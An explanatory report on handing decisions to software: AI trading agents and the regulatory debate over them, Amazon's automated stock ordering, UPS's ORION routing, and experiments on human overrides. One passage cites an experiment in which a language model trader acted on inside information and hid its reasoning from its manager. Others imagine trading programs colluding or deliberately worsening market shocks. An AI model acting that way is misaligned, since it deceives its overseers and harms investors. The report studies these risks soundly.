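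Either way, prices contain less information. In the example, competition moves the price 80 cents towards the true value and restraint moves it only 60, so a company or saver who relies on the price learns less from it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji also found lower liquidity, which the example cannot show because it fixes how far each order moves the price. In Albert Kyle's standard model of informed trading (1985), market makers set that figure. In the model's simplest version, an order moves the price about 6% further when two informed traders act as one than when they compete. Each share they buy then reflects a larger gap between price and value, so market makers react more strongly to every order, including those from ordinary investors.

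Goldstein (2026) warned the ECB's annual forum that the results could also include excess volatility and fragile prices.

### What separates the simulation from a real market

The simulated programs face the same few rivals over a very large number of similar rounds. In a real market, firms join, leave and rewrite their software, so a habit that was profitable last month may not be profitable now. A newcomer that knew the share was worth $51.20 could also keep buying at $50.60 until most of the gap had closed. These differences matter less in markets that a few firms dominate, as six did in the London races, although those races were about speed rather than private information.

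Letting a trading program experiment with real money is expensive, so a firm would probably train it first on historical prices. Those prices do not react to the program's orders, so it could not learn from them that a large order today brings fiercer competition tomorrow. It could learn this in a simulator that contained other learning programs or copies of itself. Hall describes such training as an active field of AI research but does not claim that trading firms already rely on it.

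The simulation is also weak evidence about agents built on language models, which learn mainly from text before they trade. Lagarde cited a different experiment, in which a language model playing a trader acted on inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. That is also a simulation, but it is more worrying for a firm's compliance staff because the model deceived its supervisor.

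If learning programs did hold back from competing in a real market, regulators would have trouble proving it. Investigators of human cartels look for messages and meetings, but here there would be none. An unusually wide gap between price and value could have many innocent causes. The best evidence would probably come from testing the programs, which only their owners can easily do.

### Hall's two imaginary traders

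In his 2024 speech, Hall used two imaginary neural networks to explain what could go wrong, while stressing that he had seen nothing like them in the market. The first, "Val", estimates what an asset is worth and buys it when it is cheap. If Val does this better than people, investors move their money to it, its human competitors leave the market, and prices become more accurate. Other firms then build similar models, and as they compete for the same small profits, they borrow more to keep their returns up. When conditions change in a way that is new to all the models, they all sell at once.

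Hall had seen something similar in the 1990s. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel Prize winners, nearly collapsed in 1998 after financial crises in Asia and Russia, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. The fund's risk calculations left out older data from periods of high volatility. The case is good evidence that clever traders with similar strategies can endanger a market, but weaker evidence about AI, since those traders arrived at similar strategies without it.

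Hall conceded that AI models might be as diverse as human traders and could even make markets more resilient at first. He expected them to become more alike once firms had agreed on the best design and could all process the same data. The survey's figures on suppliers partly support him, because firms that buy models from the same three providers may get similar answers. But trading firms keep private data and give their models different instructions, and nobody knows how much difference that makes.

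Even a single Val could fail suddenly. In 2014 researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a neural network identified it as a gibbon with high confidence. A tiny change in prices might likewise turn a "buy" signal into a "strong sell". Hall notes that a manager would find it very hard to tell whether the model had made an error or found real information in the price pattern.

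The second network, "Flo", predicts what other traders will do. If it predicts that a fund will keep selling, it sells first, even when the price is already too low. One danger is collusion like that in the simulations. Hall also worried that Flo could learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits, and so make a shock worse on purpose. This behavior might go unnoticed for years because it would not appear on normal trading days.

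Hall's remedies include long training in simulated markets, strict limits on losses, human oversight and a kill switch. He also suggested that firms train these programs on regulators' rule books and test whether they comply even when they could break the rules undetected. Firms would probably adopt many of these measures anyway, since an erratic program loses its owner's money. They have much less reason to look for collusion or for market panics that make them money, because other people bear the losses. Outside tests would be most valuable for detecting these two problems.

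### Whether markets need new rules

In October 2025 Hall told the Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs that scrutinises the Bank, that the Bank saw no systemic risk at that time from the use of AI in financial markets, Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He said the Bank's task was to monitor whether AI use was growing as expected and whether the Bank had overlooked any risks. In January 2026 the committee reported that the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank and the FCA exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in a letter to the committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

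In *Agents of change*, a speech at the end of June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If many agents reacted in the same way to the same event, they could make a fall in prices worse. She thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does, and said that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed. The Bank of England is running experimental simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, in which many traders buy or sell together.

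Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide controls, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose a design. A switch that stops all trading would resemble the American circuit breakers, which already apply whatever the cause of a fall. One that stops only AI agents would need a reliable way to identify their orders. It could also remove buyers when they were most needed, as happened in 2010 when many market-making programs paused at once. As with crypto exchanges, a halt in one country might also shift selling to other countries.

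Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, shortly before leaving the FPC. He warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*), but he did not call for new regulations. Legal 500 reports that Hall compared the use of agents to older forms of delegation, in which the person who acts may not want the same thing as the person who gave the instruction. He emphasised governance, transparency and accountability, and said firms should make sure agents comply with existing rules. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, had told the Treasury Committee in October that the regulator was not yet asking for new powers over AI.

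Existing rules make each firm responsible for its own programs, which works well when one firm's software fails but less well against herding. Fifty firms could each test their agents properly and stay within their own limits, and the agents might still all sell on the same afternoon. This is the best argument for Breeden's approach. The argument for waiting is that nobody has yet observed such an event, so regulators would have to guess at the right limits.

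Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, raised similar concerns on 16 November 2026, warning of herding, collusion and self-learning algorithms that could manipulate markets, CNA reports. In the Federal Reserve's stability report the week before, 87% of the people it had consulted named AI as a risk to the financial system. That figure also covers concerns about cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a possible fall in their share prices, so it does not show how many people were worried about trading.

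The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says recent incidents show how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of interacting agents. The FPC also considered how several agents reacting to similar information could affect markets, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank's concern about markets still rests mainly on reasoning, simulations and incidents at technology companies. Better evidence may come from the FCA, which has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. A firm might then have to report a bad trade that its agent attempted but its controls blocked.

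## Amazon's automatic purchasing of stock

Replenishment means repeatedly deciding how much stock to order and when. Amazon had about 20 million products to forecast when it began moving this work from its buyers to software in 2012.

### Hands off the wheel

At Amazon, a buyer was called a vendor manager. The one who handled Tide detergent, for example, worked out how much each warehouse needed and when, negotiated the price and placed the orders. In 2012 senior executives began to ask whether people needed to do this work. Staff called the resulting initiative Project Yoda, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*.

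Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's first director of machine learning, led a team that at times had more than 100 scientists. Textbook forecasting methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products that sold in large numbers, but failed for products that sold only occasionally. The team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what Amazon's staff had achieved. Amazon's models found some patterns that are easy to miss. KQED's *Optimized Prime* reports, for example, that the release of a new camera raises demand for older, cheaper cameras, and that sunscreen sales rise slightly around the winter holidays, when people travel to warm places.

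At first the vendor managers' software showed the forecasts as suggestions, and people still decided what to order. In 2015 the initiative became "Hands off the Wheel", and vendor managers were supposed to let the system do the ordering. Amazon began delegating these decisions at that point, by the definition used here.

In the early days, vendor managers could easily override the software, according to *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a 2018 Bloomberg account in the Los Angeles Times. If a brand told Amazon about a coming advertising campaign, the manager could raise the order to meet demand that the algorithm could not predict. Later, anyone who overrode the software had to justify it, and some changes needed approval from the head of a product category. Executives also set high targets for the share of work done without human intervention. Such a target gives a manager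 a reason to leave an order alone even when she has information that the software lacks. Experiments on overrides have tried to measure whether such changes improve decisions or make them worse.

Price negotiation changed too. By about 2016, suppliers who wanted a place in Amazon's "lightning deals" (short discount sales) entered an offer in an online portal instead of calling their vendor manager. Software determined whether Amazon would accept the offer and how many units it would buy. This was more a replacement for bargaining than an automated form of it, since the supplier had nobody to persuade.

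### What became of the buyers

Amazon and its former employees mostly agree about what happened to the vendor managers, though they emphasise different parts. Amazon says on its website that the purpose was to reassign people to new products, not to eliminate jobs, but that page summarises Kantrowitz's account, so it is not independent confirmation. Jeff Wilke, the former head of Amazon's consumer business, told Kantrowitz that automation freed people from repetitive tasks to work on inventions.

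A former vendor manager whom Kantrowitz calls Tim said that some product categories had gone from 12 people to three in two years. He also said that almost everyone he had known in retail had become a product manager or program manager, jobs that involve developing new products and running projects. At a meeting about the automation targets, Tim asked whether the staff were working themselves out of a job. The presenter eventually agreed that the software would reduce human involvement.

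Amazon removed many purchasing jobs but apparently kept many of the people who held them. The evidence that it kept them is weaker. Kantrowitz looked up former vendor managers on LinkedIn, and Tim described people he knew, so neither could say how many had left unwillingly. Bloomberg reported a rare round of layoffs in 2018 and expected Amazon to need fewer people to run its retail business.

Herbrich said that each remaining vendor manager had once handled a few hundred products and now handled between 10,000 and 100,000, although an Amazon spokesperson told TheWrap that these numbers were only an illustration. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, said she and her colleagues gradually lost the freedom to decide what to order for big holidays. She nevertheless told Bloomberg that the software was "a better model".

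Kwon's praise has some value as evidence because she had lost part of her job to the software. But most of the other praise comes from people who built or managed the system. Amazon's published trials compare new software with older software, so they cannot show whether the software bought stock better than the people it replaced.

### The newsvendor formula

To turn a forecast into an order, the buyer must compare the cost of ordering too little with the cost of ordering too much. The standard way to do this comes from the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing how many customers will come.

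Suppose a shop buys a toy for $6, sells it for $10 and clears any leftovers at $4. If it orders one toy too few, it misses a profit of $4. If it orders one too many, it loses $2. Let *F*(*q*) be the probability that customers want *q* toys or fewer. When the shop has already decided to order *q* toys, one more brings an expected gain of 4 × (1 − *F*(*q*)) and an expected loss of 2 × *F*(*q*). The shop should keep adding toys until the two are equal, which happens when

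*F*(*q*) = 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3

This fraction is the critical ratio. A bank weighs the costs of two kinds of mistake in the same way when it sets a threshold for refusing card payments.

If demand follows a normal distribution with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, it stays below about 113 (100 + 0.43 × 30) two-thirds of the time, so the shop should order about 113 toys. It will sell out about one time in three, which is the right result because preventing every shortage would leave too many toys to clear. The expected profit is about $335, compared with $328 for an order of 100. The difference is small for one product but adds up over millions.

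The same forecast can lead to very different orders:

| What the shop does with a leftover toy | Cost of one too many | Critical ratio | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws it away | $6.00 | 0.40 | 92 |
| Clears it at $4 | $2.00 | 0.67 | 113 |
| Sells it next week, after paying 20 cents for storage and interest | $0.20 | 0.95 | 150 |

### Why real orders are harder

Most of Amazon's products resemble the last row of the table, since a toy that does not sell this week can sell next week. This week's leftovers therefore reduce what the retailer needs to buy for next week. A common solution is a base-stock policy, in which the retailer sets a target for its stock on hand plus stock on order, and each week orders enough to reach the target.

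A base-stock policy, which orders enough to bring stock back up to a fixed level, works well if goods arrive on time and customers are willing to wait. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) explains why a large online retailer can rely on neither. Delivery times vary, and a later order may arrive before an earlier one. Surveys suggest that only 15–23% of customers will delay a purchase when an item is out of stock, so most of those sales are lost. When sales are lost and deliveries are slow, even ordering the same amount every week can do better than a base-stock policy.

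Lost sales also distort the records that the software learns from. If a shop had 30 toys and sold them all, its records do not show whether 31 customers wanted one or 300. Madeka and colleagues estimated the missing demand from visits to each product's web page. Suppose a toy's page gets 600 views while the toy is in stock and 400 after it sells out. If 5% of the first 600 visitors bought one, which is 30 sales, then about 20 of the other 400 probably would have too, so the software records a demand of 50.

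A retailer may order 100 units from a supplier and receive 75, sometimes in several shipments, as Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*. Many suppliers also set a minimum order or sell only full cases, so the retailer has to round the quantity it wanted.

### Learning to order from old records

Madeka and colleagues treated purchasing as a reinforcement-learning problem. Each week a neural network takes a product's stock, outstanding orders, past demand, page views, price, cost and the time until the next public holiday, and outputs the quantity to order. The reward is sales revenue minus the cost of the goods ordered, added up over many weeks.

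Trial and error with real stock would be expensive, so the researchers replayed historical records as a simulation. They assumed that customers would have wanted the same products whatever Amazon had ordered. This let them calculate what any other series of orders would have earned. A trading firm could not safely make the same assumption, because its own orders move prices.

The simulation tracks stock with simple arithmetic, adding each delivery and subtracting each sale, so software can calculate how much the total reward would have changed if each order had been slightly larger. If a toy ran out in week nine, ordering one more in week five might have added $4. If that extra toy never sold, it would have cost $6. The training procedure makes this calculation for many products and adjusts the network's internal numbers in the direction that raises the total. Madeka and colleagues call the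 method DirectBackprop. It is reinforcement learning only in a loose sense, since it replaces most of the trial and error with calculus.

They trained the network on 104 weeks of data from 80,000 products and tested it on 19 later weeks. A score of 100 meant doing as well as a buyer who knew all future demand, prices and delivery times. Starting from the same stock, a newsvendor rule scored 65 and the learned network scored 79. A simple adjustment of the newsvendor rule for typical delivery times scored 74, achieving nearly two-thirds of the improvement without a neural network.

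### The trials at Amazon

The researchers then tested the network on real orders for 26 weeks, randomly assigning 10,000 products either to the network or to the company's existing system, which used a newsvendor rule. Products under the network had about 12% less stock, with a margin of error of 6 points, and no measurable difference in revenue. Random assignment makes this strong evidence, because the two groups should have differed only in which system placed the orders.

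Madeka and colleagues describe the company only as one of the world's largest supply chains, but Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, all Amazon employees, confirm in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) that the experiments took place at Amazon. Andaz and colleagues, most of whom also worked at Amazon, report two more randomised trials at "a large e-retailer", using a network trained with a more realistic model of late and incomplete deliveries.

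| Change compared with the existing system | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Quantity ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | No clear change |
| Sales | No clear change | +3.4% | +1.8% |
| Reward | No clear change | +3.5% | +2.7% |

The first column describes the same trial as the 2022 paper but gives a larger fall in stock, 15.2% instead of 12%. The difference is within the margin of error. Stock and orders moved in opposite directions in the first two trials, possibly because suppliers often deliver less than a retailer orders.

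No trial produced both less stock and more sales. The network held less stock in the first trial, and in the others it sold more while holding more. Some of the extra sales may have come from the extra stock. The reward formula subtracts the purchase price of the additional goods but has no separate term for warehouse space. For the third trial, the researchers chose a network they expected to hold about as much stock as the existing system. It held 3.3% more and still earned a higher reward, which is probably the best evidence that the learned orders were better and not just larger.

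### Similar systems at JD.com and Alibaba

The Chinese retailer JD.com took a different approach. In *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, Qi, Shi and colleagues (2023) used past demand and delivery times to calculate what the best orders would have been. They then trained a neural network to produce those orders using only the information available when each order was placed. The network works out an order directly from the data, without separate forecasting and optimisation steps. In a field experiment at JD.com, it substantially reduced the costs of holding stock and of running out, compared with the company's existing practice.

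Madeka and colleagues object that a perfect order in hindsight makes no allowance for uncertainty. Suppose demand for the $6 toy is equally likely to be 70 or 130. The best order in hindsight matches demand, so a network that learns the average of those orders will order 100. Ordering 100 earns $310 on average, while ordering 130 earns $340, because a missed sale costs more than a leftover toy. How much this matters depends on how the network is trained, and JD.com's results suggest that the approach can still beat older methods.

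JD.com has since tested a newer model that combines classical methods with reinforcement learning. *ORPR* (2025) describes a 30-day trial in September 2025 in which the model ordered selected products while the company's current algorithm ordered the rest. By October the model managed 331 products, a tiny part of what a retailer of JD.com's size sells. The paper reports significant savings.

The largest documented use of deep reinforcement learning to order stock is at Alibaba, another Chinese company. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the method had earlier matched good ordering rules on some classic problems only after extensive tuning, and specialised rules often beat it. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, reduced the tuning by building the base-stock idea into the network. The network chooses a target stock level, and the stock that Alibaba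 already has or has ordered is subtracted from it to give the size of the new order. By October 2025 this system handled replenishment for all the products that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site, covering more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

In a pilot in July 2024, goods under the new system spent 9.5 fewer days in stock, relative to the change in other products. But the company had picked products with serious stock problems, and products chosen at their worst tend to improve anyway. The wider release in April 2025 is a better guide. Compared with a simulation of the older software in the same month, imported goods spent one day less in stock and domestic goods two days less, while shortages stayed about the same. Alibaba estimated that it needed 350 million yuan less stock, about 7% of the total, and saved 13.3 million yuan (under $2 million) a year in capital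 costs. That is modest for such a large system, but it excludes any savings on storage and clearance sales.

Xie and colleagues also found that their system beat Amazon's method on Alibaba's data, though the result depends on how a retailer weighs shortages against stock. The best version of Amazon's method left products out of stock on about 2.2% more days but held goods for 2.8 days less. Alibaba treats a 1% cut in shortages as worth about two days of stock, so it preferred its own system. A retailer that valued that cut at less than 1.3 days would have preferred Amazon's.

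### Misspelt colours and other bad inputs

Amazon's system once made poor forecasts for basic clothes, including white socks, which should be among the easiest products to predict. Herbrich ordered a review of the data and found 58,000 colour categories, many caused by misspellings and non-standard names. The software treated socks with a misspelt colour as a different product with a separate sales history. The forecasts recovered once the team standardised the colours.

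Herbrich said that the remaining vendor managers' work had shifted from choosing how many units to buy to finding out which input was wrong. To catch a failure like this one, they need some sense of what a reasonable order looks like, and Bainbridge's argument about fading skills applies to that judgment. Herbrich was suspicious because he thought white socks should be easy to forecast, but a manager who has never placed an order herself may not notice a wrong number for a less familiar product.

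When a neural network goes directly from data to an order, the cause of a bad order is harder to find because there may be no forecast to inspect. *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (2025) partly addresses this problem with a model that uses its own sales forecast to make the stock decision. When the decision is wrong, staff can check whether the forecast was wrong too.

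The network that Andaz and colleagues trained on realistic deliveries ordered more of the products whose suppliers tended to send too little. This is sensible purchasing, but the larger orders could hide the suppliers' shortfalls, a problem Bainbridge called camouflage, so the company needs a separate alarm for incomplete deliveries.

The simulations in the two Amazon papers used sales data that ended in August 2019 and February 2020, before the pandemic changed what people bought. They therefore provide little evidence of how a learned network would order when demand changes suddenly and past sales are a poor guide. Alibaba retrains its network about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, which helps it adapt to a lasting change but not to one that has just begun.

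Orders that are sensible for each product can together be too large for the warehouse that receives them. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (2024) tested a neural network that coordinates orders for products that share limited space. The network could outperform an established planning method, but only in simulations based on past data.

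## Delivery routes at UPS, and what happens when people override software

About 55,000 UPS drivers in the United States set out each morning to make deliveries. They used to choose the order of their stops largely for themselves, but UPS now leaves that to a program called ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation). Drivers can still depart from the program's route at any point, so the decision is not fully delegated. This also raises the question of whether people improve on software when they override it.

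### Why software cannot check every route

A van with 120 stops can visit them in about 7 × 10¹⁹⁸ orders. *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, in Transport Topics, notes that this is far more than the number of nanoseconds since the Earth formed. Exact methods can rule out most orders without checking each one, but UPS found them too slow because it knows all of a van's addresses only once the van is full, and the driver leaves immediately afterwards. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) puts the cost of one wasted minute per driver per day at $15 million a year.

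ORION therefore looks for a good route without guaranteeing that it is the best. One basic technique is to start with any route and try small changes. Suppose four stops lie at the corners of a rectangle 3 km by 4 km. A van that drives along one diagonal, then a long side, then the other diagonal covers 14 km. Visiting the two middle stops in the opposite order cuts the distance to 10 km. A 120-stop route has 7,140 stretches that software could reverse like this, few enough for a computer to try them all almost instantly.

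Eventually no single reversal improves the route, although a much better route that differs in many places may exist. Simulated annealing, one of the methods in ORION, gets around this by sometimes accepting a worse route. In the standard version, the software accepts a change that adds a cost *D* with probability exp(−*D*/*T*), where *T* is a setting that it gradually lowers. A change that adds $2 has a 61% chance of being accepted when *T* is $4, but only a 2% chance when *T* is 50 cents. The search therefore explores widely at first and later accepts few changes that make the route worse. UPS keeps the details of its own version secret.

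### How time windows and habits enter the calculation

The cheapest route to drive may deliver an urgent parcel late or take the driver through the area in an unfamiliar order. ORION treats punctuality and the usual order as soft constraints, which a route may break in exchange for a penalty. It minimises the sum of the travel cost and the penalties for waiting, lateness and departure from the usual order.

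The usual order comes from the "base route", a fixed path through an area that UPS planners had drawn up since the 1970s and that drivers roughly followed. From past deliveries, UPS worked out the range of positions in which each customer normally came, such as between third and tenth. Here is an invented choice between two routes:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Travel and waiting | $90.00 | $100.00 |
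| Parcel due by 10:30, at $2 for each minute late | 3 minutes late: $6.00 | On time: $0 |
| Florist, usually 3rd to 10th, at 50 cents for each place outside that range | 25th: $7.50 | 12th: $1.00 |
| Total | $103.50 | $101.00 |

Without the last penalty, the software would choose Route A. If that penalty is set to zero, drivers may get a strange new route every day, but if it is very high, the software reproduces the old base route and saves nothing. UPS also penalizes left turns and zigzagging across busy streets, both of which make accidents more likely.

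### From a failed first version to 55,000 drivers

Before UPS computerised its planning in 2003, a driver looked at the first few packages in the van, worked out a route for those and then repeated the process. The first version of ORION accounted for promised delivery times but not for the base route. A UPS team drove its routes in a car to test them, and after several months concluded that drivers could not use them.

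The software's routes had no regular pattern, so packages were not shelved in delivery order and a driver would have had to search for them. The software also scheduled deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when drivers were due to return there for pickups. Some customers were not where the map showed them. UPS halted the tests and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or close the project.

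The team then spent months on a single route from Lancaster, Pennsylvania, building good versions of it by hand for many days. UPS had been delivering packages for about a century but had few written rules for what made a route good. This work led the team to add the penalty for leaving the base route. In October 2007 the vice president for industrial engineering took a demonstration ride. Halfway through, he stopped and asked whether UPS had spent years teaching its drivers the wrong thing and rewarding them for it.

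The first full trial began in 2008 at a centre in York, Pennsylvania. It covered all of the centre's 20 or so drivers, so that a gain on one route could not conceal a loss on another. Results did not improve at first. They did after the team corrected the data and maps and trained the drivers and managers. UPS repeated the trial at two more centres in 2009 and then at eight others, before extending it across the country:

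| Year | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ORION | 21 | 68 | 268 | 1,697 | 7,150 | 20,094 | 38,456 | 55,000 |

Most of the labour went into preparation. Staff at first needed 17 working days to prepare one route, much of it spent correcting maps, and later cut this to six. About 700 people worked full time on introducing ORION. Every driver took two simulated rides before having to follow its routes, and managers played a computer game in which they tried to beat the software.

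### What ORION saved, and who did the sums

ORION cost UPS $295 million to develop and introduce, and UPS says it had saved $320 million by the end of 2015. Once all 55,000 drivers were using it, the company expected to save 100 million miles, 10 million gallons of fuel and $300–400 million a year. The Business Information Analysis group, which reports to UPS's chief financial officer and had no stake in the project, estimated and verified these benefits. That is better than relying on the project team's figures, but the group is still part of UPS. Five UPS employees wrote the 2017 paper, which comes from their entry for a prize.

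The figures are at least consistent. A saving of 100 million miles a year is about seven miles per driver per day for 55,000 drivers working 250 days, and the trade site Dataversity gives a typical saving of six to eight. The fuel saved would be worth only $30 million at $3 a gallon, so most of the financial saving must come from drivers' time. The remaining saving equals 18–25 minutes per driver per day at UPS's own estimate of what a minute costs, which is a realistic time for driving seven miles in town.

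It is harder to say how much of this ORION itself achieved. UPS monitored each centre before, during and after the introduction, but ORION arrived with better maps, updated work measurements and fresh training, which may have saved some miles on their own. The deployment team also stayed at each centre until the centre had shown a set improvement for at least two weeks, so results from that period may have been unusually good. Because UPS introduced ORION in stages, it could have compared centres using ORION with similar centres still waiting for it, as economists did with autoquote on the New York Stock Exchange. Holland and colleagues report no such comparison, though they say centres kept improving in their second year and beyond.

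### ORION since 2016

The original ORION fixed the order of stops before the driver left. Levis told the mapping company Esri that UPS had made all its gains with a route that never changed during the day. In 2019 UPS added turn-by-turn directions, which can guide a driver to a loading dock that is not visible from the street, according to Business Review. In January 2020 UPS announced a version that recalculates the route during the day as traffic, pickups and orders change. At the time, ORION covered more than 66,000 routes in the United States, Canada and Europe.

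By 2021, 97% of the vans with ORION had the new version. According to Supply Chain Dive, UPS's chief information officer told investors that it saved two to four miles per driver, on top of the eight saved by the original. The new version also makes decisions that the original had left to drivers, such as how to fit in a pickup that a customer requests at noon.

UPS's announcements in 2026 concern the operations around the route. ORION can only sequence deliveries for the packages in the van, and a package loaded into the wrong van has to go back to the depot. UPS has fitted its American vans with sensors that read a radio tag on each package and warn the loader if it is in the wrong van. An executive said this had cut such errors by 70%, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The tiny RFID chip has revolutionized how UPS ships packages* (2026). The company is also building a computer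 model of its whole network that updates every ten minutes, according to Constantin's *UPS is building a real-time digital twin of its entire logistics network* (2026).

UPS has gone much further in automating its customs work. The share of US-bound packages it cleared without human review rose from 21% in March 2025 to 90% by September, according to PYMNTS's *UPS Automates 90% of Daily Customs Clearances With AI Agents* (2026).

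### Merchants who changed a retailer's decisions

Holland and colleagues concede that some drivers can do better than ORION, and that it misses things a person would easily notice. Holland told Dataversity that UPS encourages those drivers to do what they believe is right. That is sensible if drivers can tell when their judgment is better than ORION's, but experiments in shops and warehouses suggest that people often can't tell when they know better than the software.

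*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer. The retailer's software made stocking decisions from data, and its merchants, the staff responsible for the products, could override them. On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

The average includes both products whose sales were still growing, where overrides raised profits, and mature and declining products, where overrides lowered them. Software has little sales history to learn from when a part is new, and a merchant may know that the cars it fits will soon need repairs. The merchant probably adds little more than a hunch once the part has ten years of sales history.

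A company may therefore gain more by allowing some overrides than by banning them all. Suppose merchants make 100 overrides, of which 20 are on growing products and gain $50 each, and 80 are on other products and lose $30 each. The retailer loses $1,400 overall. A ban would avoid that loss, but allowing overrides only on growing products would gain $1,000. Amazon's limits on its buyers' overrides discourage both kinds unless the managers who review the overrides know which kind is useful.

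*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* found a similar pattern in sales forecasts at another large retailer. Managers improved the forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but could make them worse when they had the wrong incentives or were under pressure from others in the business. Some overrides seem to reflect habit more than knowledge. In a field experiment described in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers kept postponing orders that the software recommended and rushing to place orders that it did not.

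### Packers who chose a bigger box

At Alibaba's warehouses, packers get instructions from software on which box to use and what order to pack the items in. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some had a better solution because they could see something missing from the software's data, perhaps that a coat would fold smaller than its listed size. Others could not or would not follow a complicated instruction exactly. In about three-quarters of the departures, packers switched to a larger box, according to slides on the study from Dinalog, a Dutch logistics institute.

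The departures lengthened packing time by about 50%, according to the slides. Part of that difference may reflect awkward packages, which take longer to pack and also tempt packers to switch boxes. But switching does waste time if the packer tries the small box first and has to start again.

The researchers trained a model to predict which packages Alibaba's packers would put in a larger box than instructed, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance instead of ordering packers to comply. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software. Among the packages the model flagged, the share switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

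If switching boxes makes packing take 50% longer, the drop in switches explains only about a 2.5% fall in packing time. The rest may come from packers who would have followed the old instruction and struggled to fit everything in. In that case, the overrides revealed a problem that also affected packers who never overrode the software. Larger boxes cost more and take up more space in a van, which offsets some of the benefit of faster packing.

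### When overrides stop the software from learning

Companies have another reason to restrict overrides, which is that when a manager changes a decision, nobody finds out how the software's choice would have turned out. In 2019 Amazon told managers at one of its warehouses to rely on AutoFlow, a program that recommended every 15 minutes where staff should work. They could override it if something went wrong, but were mostly to leave it alone so that it could learn from its mistakes. The former head of the shipping department told BloombergQuint that his team would have done better than the software, and that he found this hard to accept.

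Amazon faced the same disagreement in 2026, when warehouse managers overrode or switched off newer staffing software. Managers complained that the software cut staff after a brief lull in packages and took workers away from urgent areas, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), a summary of a Business Insider report. An internal planning document listed "hard enforcement" as the goal for the year. According to another, cited in El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, Amazon could not properly measure an algorithm's accuracy without controlling how people used it. Amazon replied that it was testing the tools at a few sites, that managers still made the final decisions and that the quotations came from an early planning document.

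Amazon's argument about measurement is good, but it does not require a general ban on overrides. A company can leave a random selection of decisions to the software and compare the results with those of decisions that managers were free to change. It would then learn whether the managers' complaints were right, which it cannot do if it forces every manager to comply.

### Amazon's attempt to learn from its drivers

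Amazon's delivery drivers also often depart from the routes its software plans, according to Wu, Song and colleagues (2022) of Amazon Web Services. Drivers know which roads are difficult in heavy traffic, where they can park and which stops they can conveniently serve together, MIT News explains, and existing routing models leave much of this out. UPS had studied routes by hand and added its drivers' habits to ORION. In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a competition to test whether software could learn such knowledge from records of past routes.

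Teams in Amazon's routing challenge had to train models to predict the routes that experienced drivers would choose. Each team received about 6,100 past routes from five areas of the United States. The organisers kept more than 3,000 others for the evaluation, according to *Amazon's Last Mile MIT CTL Routing Research Challenge*, an account by ISEP, the Portuguese engineering school whose team came fourth. More than 220 teams took part, and 45 reached the final round. Bill Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun won the $100,000 first prize, according to the University of Waterloo's *Bill Cook's team announced as winner* (2021).

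Inverse optimisation is one way to learn from such records. The software starts with the routes that drivers took and looks for penalties for each leg that would make those routes the best. Suppose drivers regularly visit a school before a bank, although the opposite order is two minutes quicker on the map. The software then adds a penalty of at least two minutes to going to the bank first. It can do this without data on the reason, such as the bank's car park being full until ten. But it needs many examples, because a single driver might have had a personal reason for the detour.

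The competition rewarded models for predicting drivers' choices, not for finding better routes, and a model that copies drivers will also copy their bad habits. The UPS vice president's question on the demonstration ride is a reason for caution, because drivers had learned some of those habits from the company itself. At Alibaba, only some departures reflected better information. To find out which of its drivers' detours are worth copying, Amazon would have to test the learned routes on the road and measure time, distance and late deliveries.

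### What an override is worth

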